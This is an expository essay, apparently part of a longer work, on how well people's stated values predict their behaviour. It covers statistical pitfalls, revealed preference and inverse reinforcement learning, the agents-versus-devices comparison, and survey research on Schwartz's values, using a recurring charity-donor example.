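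A study of 100 people would miss the 1.2-point gain about three times in four. Small samples also make forecasts less accurate, because each number added to a formula is estimated with some error. In the familiar setting, a charity that built its formulas on fewer than about 65 donors would, on average, forecast new donors less accurately using the value than without it, even though the value carries some information.

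### Where false gains come from

If Maria rates the importance of helping and reports her own gifts in the same sitting, the two answers can agree for reasons unrelated to her values or her gifts. She may want to look generous, tend to agree with whatever a form says, or be in a generous mood that day. Researchers call the resulting distortion common-method bias. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) brings together seven analyses that split the variance in questionnaire answers and similar measures into parts. On average, 41 per cent came from what researchers meant to measure, 24 per cent from the method of measurement, and most of the rest from random error. If 24 per cent of the variance in each of two questionnaires came from exactly the same habit of answering, they would correlate at 0.24 even if they measured unrelated things. That is about as large as the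 correlations White and colleagues found between later giving and people's attitudes or moral norms.

Methods are rarely shared so completely, and some of the scholars whom Podsakoff and colleagues cite call the problem exaggerated, or even an urban legend. The bias can also make a correlation too small. How much it matters in this test depends largely on which measures share a method. If values and later gifts both come from the donor's own answers but past gifts come from bank records, the test unfairly favors the value over the baseline. If past gifts also come from the donor's answers, the baseline already includes some of the same exaggeration. Using bank records for the later gifts largely removes the problem.

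O'Siochru, Blinkhorn and Lundie (2022), in *Issues of validity*, object to treating the wish to look good as an error. Someone who gives the socially approved answer on a questionnaire may also do the socially approved thing, so the answer is a fair guide to conduct. This seems right for a staff-room collection, where colleagues see who contributes, but much less convincing for an anonymous gift. O'Siochru and colleagues suggest asking people what they think others expect of them as well as what they value. A careful forecaster would include those expectations in the baseline.

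A false gain can also arise when the baseline includes only a poor measure of the right variable. Westfall and Yarkoni give the example of ice cream sales, which correlate with deaths in swimming pools because people buy more ice cream on hot days, and more people swim and drown. In their simulated data for 120 days, the correlation is 0.49, and it vanishes once they control for the recorded temperature. When they control instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a partial correlation of 0.33 remains, because the ratings measure temperature poorly and ice cream sales contain some of the information they miss. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, ice cream sales appeared to contribute independently in 92 per cent of the runs.

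Stated values can stand in for past behaviour in the same way. Suppose that in the invented example the value correlates with later giving at only 0.20, which is what its link with past giving alone would produce. With a perfect measure of past giving, the value adds nothing. Now suppose that half the variance in the measure of past giving is error, because donors misremember or because a single year's gifts are a poor guide to how they usually give. The value then appears to add 1.1 points, which is too close to the real gain of 1.2 points in the original example for anyone to tell the two apart by size.

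A larger sample makes this mistake more likely because it gives the study more power to detect the leftover correlation. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate how often a predictor that contributes nothing of its own would pass the usual test when error makes up 60 per cent of the variance in both the predictor and the control. This happens 19 per cent of the time with 300 people and correlations of 0.4, and 76 per cent of the time with 30,000 people and correlations of only 0.2. The nominal rate is 5 per cent in both cases.

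Whether such a gain counts as false depends on the question. A charity with only poor records of past gifts will forecast better if it adds the questionnaire, because the answers partly make up for the missing data. But the charity would be wrong to conclude that values add information that good records would lack. It might do better to spend its money on five years of bank data.

Researchers can also use structural equation models, which allow for the error in each measure. Westfall and Yarkoni compared these models with ordinary regression on data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things, grouped into 60 kinds of behaviour. Both questionnaires measured extraversion, conscientiousness and openness. In ordinary regression, each questionnaire's version of these traits seemed to add something to the other's for many of the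 behaviours, but in the structural models it almost never did. Scores for honesty and humility, which only one of the questionnaires measured, still improved the prediction of some behaviours, so the stricter method does not remove every gain. However, structural models need data from more people. When the predictors overlap heavily and error makes up 20 per cent of the control's variance, detecting a partial correlation of 0.1 takes about 1,600 people instead of 800. When error makes up 60 per cent, it takes tens of thousands.

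Even with error-free measures, researchers can produce a false gain in predictive power if they choose the analysis after seeing the results. *Neural reward-related reactions to monetary gains for self and charity* shows how easily five predictors can seem to explain what 31 people do. *Description, prediction and causation* describes a more extreme demonstration, in which someone generated 100 cases of 51 unrelated variables and used 50 of the variables to "predict" the last. The 50 predictors appeared to explain 60 per cent of the variance. The best four, chosen afterwards, still appeared to explain 18 per cent, with a very small p-value (the chance of a result at least that strong if the variables were unrelated). Yarkoni and Westfall calculate that 20 weak but real predictors, fitted to 50 people, would on average appear to explain 45 per cent of the variance in those people but would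 explain only 2 per cent in new people.

Studies of values can test many correlations, which lets researchers report only the ones that support their hypothesis. A researcher who pairs each of Schwartz's ten values with five kinds of giving has 50 correlations to look at, and should expect two or three to pass the usual significance test by chance. In a survey that Yarkoni and Westfall cite, 46 per cent of psychologists admitted to reporting only the studies that "worked", and 38 per cent admitted to deciding whether to exclude data after seeing how it would affect the results.

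The choice of questionnaire can create the same problem over many years. According to O'Siochru and colleagues, researchers doubt the validity of a value questionnaire that fails to predict relevant behaviour. If they drop the questionnaires that fail and keep the ones that succeed, values will seem to predict behaviour whether or not they do. To avoid this, researchers need to name the questionnaire, the behaviour and the formula before they see the results, and score the new cases only once.

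### When values caused the past behaviour

Controlling for past behaviour can also hide a real effect, as with the standing order Maria set up because she cares about the poor. In the version of the example where the value correlates with later giving at 0.20 and past giving is perfectly measured, adding the value does not improve the prediction. But if values affect past giving, which in turn affects later giving, making these donors care more before they began giving would have raised what they give today. Raising the value by one standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ) would have raised later giving by 0.2 standard deviations.

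The same three correlations would arise if giving influenced stated values rather than the reverse. People might start giving because a friend asked them to, carry on from habit and come to think of themselves as caring because they give. Changing their values would then have no effect on their giving. *Why controlling for a variable doesn't usually work* uses the example of drinking to show that when several causal stories fit the same observations equally well, no statistical adjustment will identify the true one. Someone has to intervene, for instance by making people drink more.

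If the questionnaire adds no predictive power, the charity can do without it, provided that its study was large enough to detect a useful gain. But a school can't conclude from the same result that values have no effect on giving. To estimate the total effect of values, the school should not control for behaviour that those values may have produced. It could measure values before a habit forms, for example when pupils first have money of their own, but it would still have to account for anything that influences both their values and their giving, such as their parents.

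If adding stated values improves a model's predictions, that does not show that the values cause the behavior. In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice warns that the models that predict best are often deliberately unrealistic, because simplifying a model can reduce its errors on new cases. Two models can predict equally well but suggest conflicting explanations.

### Noise ceilings and scoring rules

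How much Maria gives in a given year depends partly on chance, such as whether she was at home when a collector called. No forecast can predict that part, so even the best possible forecast would not explain all the variance. The highest score a forecast can reach is called the noise ceiling.

One way to estimate how much of the variance in a behaviour is predictable is to measure the behaviour twice under the same conditions. Suppose the charity adds up each donor's gifts in the odd-numbered weeks and in the even-numbered weeks, and the two totals correlate at 0.43. Each total covers only half the year, so it is noisier than a full-year total. A standard correction, 2r / (1 + r), gives 0.60 for the full year, so no forecast should explain more than about 60 per cent of the variance. As a share of that 60 per cent, the 25 per cent that past giving explained in the worked example becomes 42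 per cent, and the gain from adding the value rises from 1.2 points to 2.

This ceiling may be too high. If Maria loses her job in February, she will give less in both the odd and the even weeks, so the method counts the drop as predictable even though nobody could have foreseen it in January. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts call for a better account of the limits to prediction in social life, because without one it is hard to know how much accuracy to expect. The ceiling matters most when a test finds no gain from values. If the ceiling is 5 per cent, that result is very weak evidence about whether values help prediction.

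Many forecasts concern whether something will happen, and these are naturally expressed as probabilities. Scoring them by the percentage that turn out right can miss a real improvement. Suppose 80 per cent of donors give again, and the baseline assigns each of them a probability of 0.8. The questionnaire divides them into two equal groups, and 90 per cent of one group give again, compared with 70 per cent of the other. The forecast that uses the questionnaire is better, but it still predicts that every donor is more likely than not to give, so it is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as the baseline.

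A proper scoring rule avoids this by giving forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. One such rule is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes that Maria has a 70 per cent chance of giving can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 0.7 and 0.30 by saying 1. (If the rule used the plain difference instead of its square, saying 1 would give the better expected score.) For the two groups of donors, adding the questionnaire lowers the average Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15.

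The logarithmic score, another proper rule, measures how surprising the outcome was given the forecast. It is measured in bits, the unit Dennett used to decide whether a pattern was real. In this example, knowing a donor's group saves about 0.05 bits per donor, but stating the group takes one bit. By Dennett's standard, the value would shorten the description of Maria's conduct only if it helped as much with more than 20 separate forecasts. After that many, a forecaster might well have learned the same thing from her record.

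### Is the statement about this person?

Suppose Maria says she cares more about sick children than about opera, and then gives more to the children's hospital than to the opera house. Her giving matches her statement, but almost anyone would have said and done the same. If researchers measure how well each person's ranking of ten causes agrees with that person's gifts, they may find high correlations that contain no information about how individuals differ.

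As a control, researchers can predict Maria's gifts from what similar people do, such as other teachers of her age in the same town, without asking her anything. Her statement adds predictive power only if it improves on that forecast. Researchers can also predict Maria's gifts from another teacher's questionnaire answers. If those work as well as her own, the answers describe teachers, or people in general, and asking Maria was unnecessary. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) applied similar controls to AI language models in *Strangers to Themselves*.

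The group of similar people must exclude Maria and be large enough that one unusual member does not distort the average. Members of a narrow group, such as people from the same church who volunteer at the same food bank, already share many of Maria's values, so her answers may add little to a forecast based on the group. Values could still matter, since they may be why these people joined.

### Familiar settings, new settings and interventions

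Anyone who claims that values help in a familiar setting, where past behaviour predicts best, should say in advance how large a gain would be worth having. For the charity, that might be a gain large enough to cover the cost of the questionnaire. If the whole range of plausible gains falls below that threshold, the result counts against the claim. Failing to find a statistically significant gain is weaker evidence against it, especially in a study with only 100 participants.

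Bennett's condition suggests that values are most likely to improve predictions in new settings, such as after Maria's food bank closes. In the worked example, the gain in a changed setting was 5.8 points, but this assumed that the value's correlation with later giving stayed at 0.3. If that correlation also fell, to 0.1, the gain would be less than a tenth of a point. Only data from changed settings can show whether values keep their predictive power better than past behaviour does.

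The forecaster also has to know how much weight to give each predictor after the change, and the old weights can be badly wrong. Suppose the charity applies the formulas from the familiar setting to the changed one, and the average gift and the spread of gifts stay the same. The baseline's squared error is then 5 per cent larger than if the charity had guessed the average gift for everyone. Adding the value from the questionnaire reduces the error, but it is still about 1 per cent larger than if the charity had ignored both predictors and guessed the average.

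A fair test needs several changes, such as the closure of a dozen food banks in different towns, because the results of a single closure, however many people it affected, could reflect something peculiar to that town. Researchers fit the formulas to data from some closures and test them on the others. Testing new people from a town in the original data would not be enough, because the formulas would already be fitted to that town's reaction. If stated values added no useful accuracy across the test closures, even though the noise ceiling was high and past behaviour predicted poorly, that would count against the claim.

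A predictor can also stop working after an intervention. If Maria's stated value improves the forecast only because caring people receive more requests for money, it should stop helping once the charity sends everyone the same number of requests. To test this, the charity can randomly choose which donors get a standard number of requests. If stated values no longer improve the forecast for that group but still do for the rest, they helped only because they tracked how many requests each donor received.

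Testing whether values cause behaviour requires changing the values, as character education programmes try to do. O'Siochru and colleagues point out that to credit such a programme with a change in behaviour, a school often has to show that pupils' values changed too. Even if pupils then report different values and give more, the programme might have taught them what to write on a questionnaire and separately changed their giving by making it normal among their friends. It would help to include a programme that encourages giving without discussing values, and to measure gifts long afterwards through records that the pupils don't fill in.

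The causal claim would be doubtful if a programme clearly changed pupils' values but not their behaviour, or if behaviour changed just as much in the programme that did not change values. But a single school is unlikely to have enough pupils to see either result clearly. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a programme raises the value by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation increase in the value raises giving by 0.2 standard deviations. Giving would then rise by 0.06 standard deviations, and a randomised trial would need about 8,700 pupils to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

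## Mathematical limits on inferring values from behaviour

The charity could try to infer Maria's values from what she does instead of sending her a questionnaire. Economists have long done this with shoppers, and they call a preference inferred from actual choices a revealed preference. Mathematicians have studied how much such choices can reveal.

### Consistent choices

Suppose Maria spends €10 a week on rice and beans for the food bank. In the first week, rice costs €2 a kilo and beans cost €1, and she buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of beans. In the second week the prices are swapped, and she buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans. The second basket would have cost only €8 in the first week, so she could have bought it then and had €2 left for more food. The first basket would likewise have cost €8 in the second week. If her ranking of baskets stays the same and she always prefers more food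 to less, she can't have chosen the best basket she could afford both times.

Economists test for such conflicts with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) explains in detail. A shopper who buys one basket when another costs no more reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other costs less, she reveals that she strictly prefers the first. GARP forbids any chain of these preferences that includes a strict one and leads back to the basket where it started. Economists can apply the test to data from laboratory experiments or shop scanners, and *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) uses both.

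The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a shopper's purchases satisfy GARP, there is a utility function that fits them. A utility function gives every basket a number, and it fits if no basket she could have afforded has a higher number than the one she bought. Afriat's function also gives a higher number to any basket with more food. Without that requirement, the result would be trivial, because a function that gives every basket the same number fits any purchases.

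The proof shows how to build the function. Suppose Maria had instead bought 2 kilos of rice and 6 of beans in the first week, and 6 of rice and 2 of beans in the second. Each basket would have cost €14 in the other week, so these purchases don't conflict. If r and b are the kilos of rice and beans, one utility function that fits is

U = the smaller of (2r + b − 10) and (r + 2b − 10)

Each bracket is the cost of the basket at one week's prices, minus the €10 she spent. Both of her baskets score 0, and no other basket she could have afforded scores higher.

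This function comes entirely from her receipts, so its fit is no evidence that anything like it caused her purchases. She might never compare baskets. A shopper who always spends half her money on rice and half on beans will satisfy GARP at any prices, because this rule maximises r × b. An economist could truthfully describe her as maximising that product, even though she only splits her money in half.

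The function doesn't determine what she will buy next either. If the second bracket subtracts 7 instead of 10, the new function fits both purchases just as well. Suppose rice and beans both cost €1.50 and Maria has €12 to spend. The original function predicts 4 kilos of each, and the new one predicts 5.5 kilos of rice and 2.5 of beans. Afriat's theorem guarantees that at least one function fits, but usually many do, and they can give different predictions for prices she has not yet faced.

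### Recovering a reward from actions

Computer scientists study a similar problem with actions that unfold over time. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical reward for what it does in each situation. It looks for a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, that earns as much reward as possible in the long run. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an observed policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

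Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal, and there are always many. One of them gives every action the same reward, which makes every policy equally good. That reward function fits Maria spending her Saturdays at the food bank as well as it fits her spending them in bed, so it can't be used to predict which she will do.

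To exclude such cases, Ng and Russell looked for the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. They also preferred rewards that are zero in most situations, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Both are reasonable ways to choose among rewards, but they reflect the researchers' preferences rather than evidence about the agent.

Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change what the agent wants most. But suppose Maria goes to the food bank on Saturdays either because she wants to help or because a friend volunteers there. A reward for helping and a reward for seeing the friend would lead to the same visits until the friend moved to another food bank. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports from earlier work that watching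 an agent in several environments can therefore help narrow down which reward it is pursuing.

### When the agent may be making mistakes

These methods assume that people are good at getting what they want, perhaps with random errors. But people also make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can infer about what someone wants without assuming anything about how well she pursues it.

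In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting as if he holds those cards. Alice calls his bet, which ends the hand. She may want to win the money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that she will lose if she calls. These opposite aims lead to the same choice because Alice has judged Bob's hand differently in each case.

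Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner is everything that turns wants into actions, including skill, bias and error. An observer sees only the resulting policy. The smallest example needs just two actions. Suppose Maria gives €50 when she could have kept it:

| Reward for giving | Reward for keeping | Planner | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
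| 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward | Gives |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Gives |
| 0 | 0 | Gives whatever the rewards are | Gives |

In the top row, Maria wants to give and succeeds. In the middle row, she wants to keep the money but chooses the action that least achieves this. A maximiser of R and a minimiser of −R always make the same choices, however many situations an observer watches, because reversing the planner cancels out reversing the reward. In the bottom row, she wants nothing in particular. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

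Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program can also produce Maria's policy with a little extra code, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The empty explanation in the bottom row is hardly longer than that program, because it consists of her policy plus an instruction to ignore a reward of zero, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.

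An explanation that people would believe is probably longer, since it has to specify all of Maria's biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need such details for every bias. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture, and their reasons for it are mostly qualitative.

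The problem of opposites doesn't depend on that conjecture. Adding two minus signs turns any explanation into its opposite, so the two programs have almost the same length. One could invent a programming language in which the intended explanation is very short, but it would be short only because of the choice of language. Taking running time into account as well as length doesn't solve the problem either.

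### What this means for forecasts

An observer can still predict all of Maria's actions perfectly, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that he knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that have not yet come up. Every explanation compatible with that policy gives the same predictions.

The explanations predict different things if Maria changes. Suppose a course in decision-making made her perfectly rational. She would go on giving if she had been maximising R, but would stop if she had been minimising −R. The explanations also imply different ways to help her. An assistant who thought she wanted to keep her money would cancel her donations. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function he can't rule out under which he falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible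 shortfall.

In practice, forecasters see only a few of an agent's choices in a few settings, not its whole policy. Explanations that fit those choices equally well can therefore lead to different predictions about the next one, as the two utility functions did for rice and beans. More observations can settle some questions, such as whether Maria comes to the food bank for her friend, but not whether she maximises R or minimises −R.

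### Could the agent just say what it values?

If Maria says that she wants to help people, her answer does not by itself rule out the middle row of the table. Answering a question is also an action, so her policy includes what she says when asked. A planner that makes her do the opposite of what she wants could also make her say the opposite. To rule that out, the observer has to assume that her statements usually match her values, which the observer cannot prove from her behaviour without a further assumption.

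The assumption is reasonable in most cases, but it is not always safe. If Alice says she is playing to win, her statement fits both explanations of her call equally well, because someone who wanted to flatter Bob by losing would hardly tell him so. Even sincere statements can be unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and other research in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. An observer who relies on such statements has to decide which version to believe.

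A forecaster can use the statements without deciding whether they are true. The charity's formula gives the questionnaire answer whatever weight best predicts later gifts. If people who cared about helping tended to deny it, the weight would be negative and the formula would work equally well. The mathematical results therefore show that a successful prediction does not prove that the statement was true, but they do not show that stated values are useless for prediction.

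The assumption matters more when the charity has no relevant data. If Maria's food bank closes and nobody has studied such closures, the charity can't estimate how much weight to give her answer, so it has to take her answer roughly at face value.

### How much do we need to assume?

People infer what others want all the time and often agree, so one reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that ordinary assumptions are good enough. For example, if we assume that people's actions usually serve their aims better than most of the alternatives would, we can dismiss the Maria who always does the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such judgements, and think they can do so because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that people can't have learned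 them from observation alone.

In their poker example, we could probably find out what Alice wanted by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards. If she called whenever she had the better hand, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would be assuming that she was trying to get what she wanted, which is the assumption in dispute. For most purposes this doesn't matter, because nobody seriously believes that a poker player would understand the game perfectly and always act against her own wishes.

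The assumptions are less reliable for questions of degree. If Maria says she wants to save for retirement but spends her money on holidays, she may lack self-control or she may not care much about retirement, and observers can reasonably disagree about which. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

Slightly wrong assumptions could also lead to serious errors. For example, most methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, while psychologists have found that people put extra weight on the present. Skalse and Abate cite an experiment in which wrong assumptions about how people choose led to large errors in the inferred reward. The errors shrank as the assumptions became more accurate, but Skalse and Abate think no realistic model of human choice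 will ever be completely accurate, so it matters how large an error a small inaccuracy can cause.

Another reply is that a description of someone's values can be useful even if it isn't uniquely correct. A program that learns to drive by watching people does not need to know what they really wanted, provided the reward it infers makes it drive well. Such a reward may also work better in new places than a copy of the drivers' movements. If a road is closed, a program that knows a driver's destination can still look for another route, which it couldn't do from a list of his usual turns. Bennett saw the same advantage in describing an animal by its goal.

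Someone might also choose a description of Maria's values for reasons that have little to do with prediction. A friend who wants to advise her well may sensibly prefer the description she would accept after thinking it over, even if a less flattering one predicts her spending better. That gives a forecaster no reason to use the friend's description.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) addresses a separate question, whether it helps to describe something in terms of goals at all. It turns Dennett's contrast between the intentional and physical stances into a calculation. An observer watches a triangle move around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons, and compares two descriptions of it. In the first, the triangle is an agent trying to reach one of the balloons, though it sometimes takes a wrong step. In the second, it is a device that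 reacts only to what is directly in front of it and to the direction of its last move.

The observer starts by giving the two descriptions equal odds. He then works out how probable the triangle's actual moves were under each description and changes the odds in proportion. Neither description specifies in advance how reliable the triangle is, so the calculation averages over all possible levels of reliability. Each description's predictions therefore depend on the moves so far.

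In an invented example, the triangle takes six steps along a corridor, turns into a side passage although the way ahead is clear, and reaches the magenta balloon four steps later. Each step is the single best one for reaching that balloon. Under the agent description, the first correct step has a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4 and so on, so the probability of all ten is 1/11. Because the observer did not know beforehand which of the four balloons was the target, the overall probability falls to about 1/44.

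The device description first gives each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 in every new local situation, then raises the probability of whatever the triangle does there. Because the triangle keeps going right when the way is clear, the probability of that move soon rises. When the triangle then turns, the description gives the turn a low probability because nothing in front of the triangle has changed. The probability of all ten steps is 1/33,600 under the device description and 1/44 under the agent description, so the observer should now be 99.9 per cent sure that the agent description is better.

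Orseau and colleagues tried the full calculation on several paths. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each description assigned to the path. A lower number means a better fit, and each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
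| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a slow route | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changes its target on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The agent description was better for the slow route, even though the route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, because the blue balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was better described as a device, although its behaviour could be read as wanting to avoid walls. For the path with a change of target, the agent description was better only when it allowed for such changes. Without that allowance, it scored 92.1, which was worse than the device description.

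The random path shows a weakness of comparing only two descriptions. The calculation gave a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device. But an observer who gave each direction a probability of 1/4 at every step would have had a score of 138.6, which is lower, and therefore better, than the score of either description. As with the charity's questionnaire, a description can score better than the alternative and still be worse than a very simple baseline.

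The result also depends on what each description includes. The agent description uses a map of the whole grid to find the shortest routes, while the device description uses only the square ahead and the last move. A device with a map might have done much better. Orseau and colleagues point out that if the devices include every possible computer program, some of them will contain the agent's goals and planning. Describing an agent as a device then requires only a fixed amount of extra information, however long the observer watches. A goal-based description therefore has the greatest advantage over a device description when the observer has limited data or can consider only simple mechanisms.

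The observer in these tests infers the triangle's target without asking. If the triangle could truthfully announce its target before setting off, the announcement would give him at most two bits of information, because he is choosing among four equally likely balloons. On most paths he would soon have worked out the target from the triangle's movements. The announcement would be more useful on the path where the target changed. After the triangle turned back, the calculation could not identify the new target until the triangle had passed the entrance to the middle corridor. An announcement at the turn would have told the observer sooner, if he had reason to believe it.

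## Surveys that compare people's stated values with what they do

Psychologists who study values usually ask people about them and compare the answers with behaviour. Most now use a theory that Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. It has ten values arranged in a circle: universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, which is next to universalism.

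Neighbouring values have compatible goals, and values on opposite sides have conflicting ones. Someone who cares about universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) will probably also care about benevolence (the welfare of family, friends and others close to them). Both conflict with power and achievement. Similarly, self-direction, stimulation and hedonism conflict with tradition, conformity and security. *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries* (Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen, 2024) reports that researchers have found this pattern in more than 300 samples from over 80 countries. The pattern is evidence about how values relate to each other, but it doesn't show how well they predict behaviour.

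In 2012, Schwartz and his colleagues divided the circle into nineteen narrower values. They split universalism, for example, into concern for all people, care for nature and tolerance of those who are different. Under these definitions, Maria's wish to help strangers at the food bank is mainly universalism, because benevolence covers only people close to her.

One common questionnaire for the nineteen values has 57 short descriptions of imaginary people of the respondent's own sex. Respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much each imaginary person is like them. For example, a woman rates how much she is like a woman who thinks it is important to look after nature. Researchers often subtract each respondent's average rating from their score on each value, because some people rate everything highly and Schwartz's theory is about priorities. If Maria gives universalism a 5 and her average is 4.5, her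 adjusted score is 0.5. A colleague who gives it a 5 but averages 3.5 has an adjusted score of 1.5, so universalism ranks higher among his priorities than among hers.

### Which acts express a value?

Researchers usually choose acts that should express a particular value and ask people how often they do them. Doing something risky for the thrill of it might express stimulation, for example, and celebrating a religious holiday might express tradition. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, reported three studies of this kind, using common, recurring behaviours. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the acts that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to theirs, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally.

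Choosing acts for their link with a value makes values seem better at predicting behaviour. Celebrating religious holidays is almost part of what it means to value religious tradition, so we would expect the two to correlate. A forecaster often wants to predict something that nobody picked for its link with a value, such as whether Maria will change jobs.

Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) removed this advantage in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* by using an existing list of 209 everyday acts, which its author had not designed with values in mind. They asked 703 people how often they did each act and found clear links for only four of the nineteen values: stimulation, tradition, care for nature and independence of thought. Six others had weak, mostly negative links. For example, people who valued freedom of action took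 part in religious practices less often. The remaining nine had no noticeable links with any of the acts.

The 209 acts and nineteen values give 3,971 correlations, about 200 of which would pass the usual significance test by chance. Stimulation and tradition are the most convincing of the four because they also ranked highest in Bardi and Schwartz's studies, which used different acts.

In a second study, Skimina and colleagues contacted 374 people seven times a day for a week. Each time, they asked what the person had been doing in the last 15 minutes and how important nine of the values had been to them while they did it. Asking so soon avoids errors of memory, and the 9,416 acts in the analysis could be of any kind. But people rated the values after they had acted, so a forecaster would not have the ratings in advance, and a rating may be partly an explanation of what the person had just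 done.

### Who reports the behaviour?

In most of this research, the same person reports both their values and their actions. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries*, which asked people in Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland and Portugal about morally relevant things they had done, warns that values match people's reports about themselves more closely than they match actual behaviour or other people's reports. This is because values are part of people's identity and people want to seem consistent. Common-method bias, which comes from measuring values and actions in the same way, also makes the match look closer.

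One way to reduce bias in self-reports is to ask someone else how the participant behaves. Schwartz and colleagues studied 1,857 people in four countries and also used ratings by partners. A partner's rating is not affected by the participant's wish to look good on the form, but the partner has probably heard the participant talk about what matters to him and may be more likely to remember occasions that fit what he said. Skimina and colleagues summarise that research as showing that an act often depends on more than one value, because values on one side of the circle encourage it and values on the opposite side discourage it.

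Records of what people did would be better still, but most of these surveys don't have them. Even the voting studies rely on people saying how they voted. Bekkers's group found survey reports of donations fairly accurate, but nobody can easily check how often a person tried to understand someone she disagreed with. If someone else reported the acts, the correlations would probably shrink by quite different proportions, with the largest drops for vague and flattering acts.

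### Comparing the questionnaires

In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018) gave 271 psychology students at Cardiff University seven measures of values to see which best predicted what the students said they did. The researchers dropped four, mostly because answers to the items within each measure were not consistent enough. The remaining three were Schwartz's nineteen values, a rival list of six by the psychologist Valdiney Gouveia, and the point-dividing task that Nezlek used. The main analysis covered 236 students, 212 of them women.

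| Measure | Helping others | Protecting the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's nineteen values | 14% | 23% |
| Gouveia's six values | 6% | 8% |
| Dividing points with a stranger | under 1% | 2% |

The percentages are shares of variance explained, adjusted for the number of predictors. They still overstate how well the formula would predict what new students do. By a standard calculation, the 14 per cent for helping would fall to about 6 per cent, and the 23 per cent for the environment to about 16 per cent.

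Care for nature alone correlated at 0.48 with the students' reports of their environmental behaviour, which accounts for 23 per cent of the variance. The other eighteen values added little to the prediction. Care for nature is also unusually closely related to the behaviours measured, such as turning off lights and taking the bus.

The results for helping are harder to interpret. Students reported how often they had done things such as giving money to charity or giving a stranger a lift. Valuing care for people close to you correlated with helping at 0.17, and valuing power over others at 0.16. It seems more likely that some students gave high ratings to everything, including how often they had helped, than that both values lead people to help about equally. Both correlations are small enough that the bias from measuring values and helping with the same method, self-report, could produce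 them on its own.

Hanel and colleagues had expected the point-dividing task to be the best predictor of helping, since dividing points fairly is a small act of generosity. But students who usually split the points evenly scored 2.70 out of 5 on the helping scale, and the others scored 2.68. Either the task or the students' own reports are a poor guide to everyday helping, but we can't tell which because the study had no outside record of what the students did.

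### Voting

A vote is a specific act with consequences for other people, and studies of voting have much larger samples. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen analyzed European Social Survey data from 20,464 voters in 20 countries, who reported their values and the party they had voted for at the last national election. Since parties differ between countries, they replaced each party's name with political scientists' ratings of its positions.

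The model included the ten values, the country, and the voter's age and sex. The values accounted for 8 per cent of the variance within countries on the cultural dimension, which runs from green and liberal parties to traditional and nationalist ones. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. The values accounted for 4 per cent of the variance on the economic dimension and 1 per cent for how strongly the party opposed elites. Of the ten values, universalism mattered most.

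The survey's short questionnaire may understate the link between values and behaviour. It measures universalism with three items and every other value with two, and only 40 to 72 per cent of the variance in a score is reliable, depending on the value and the country. The rest is random error, which proportionally reduces how much of the variance in behaviour a value can explain.

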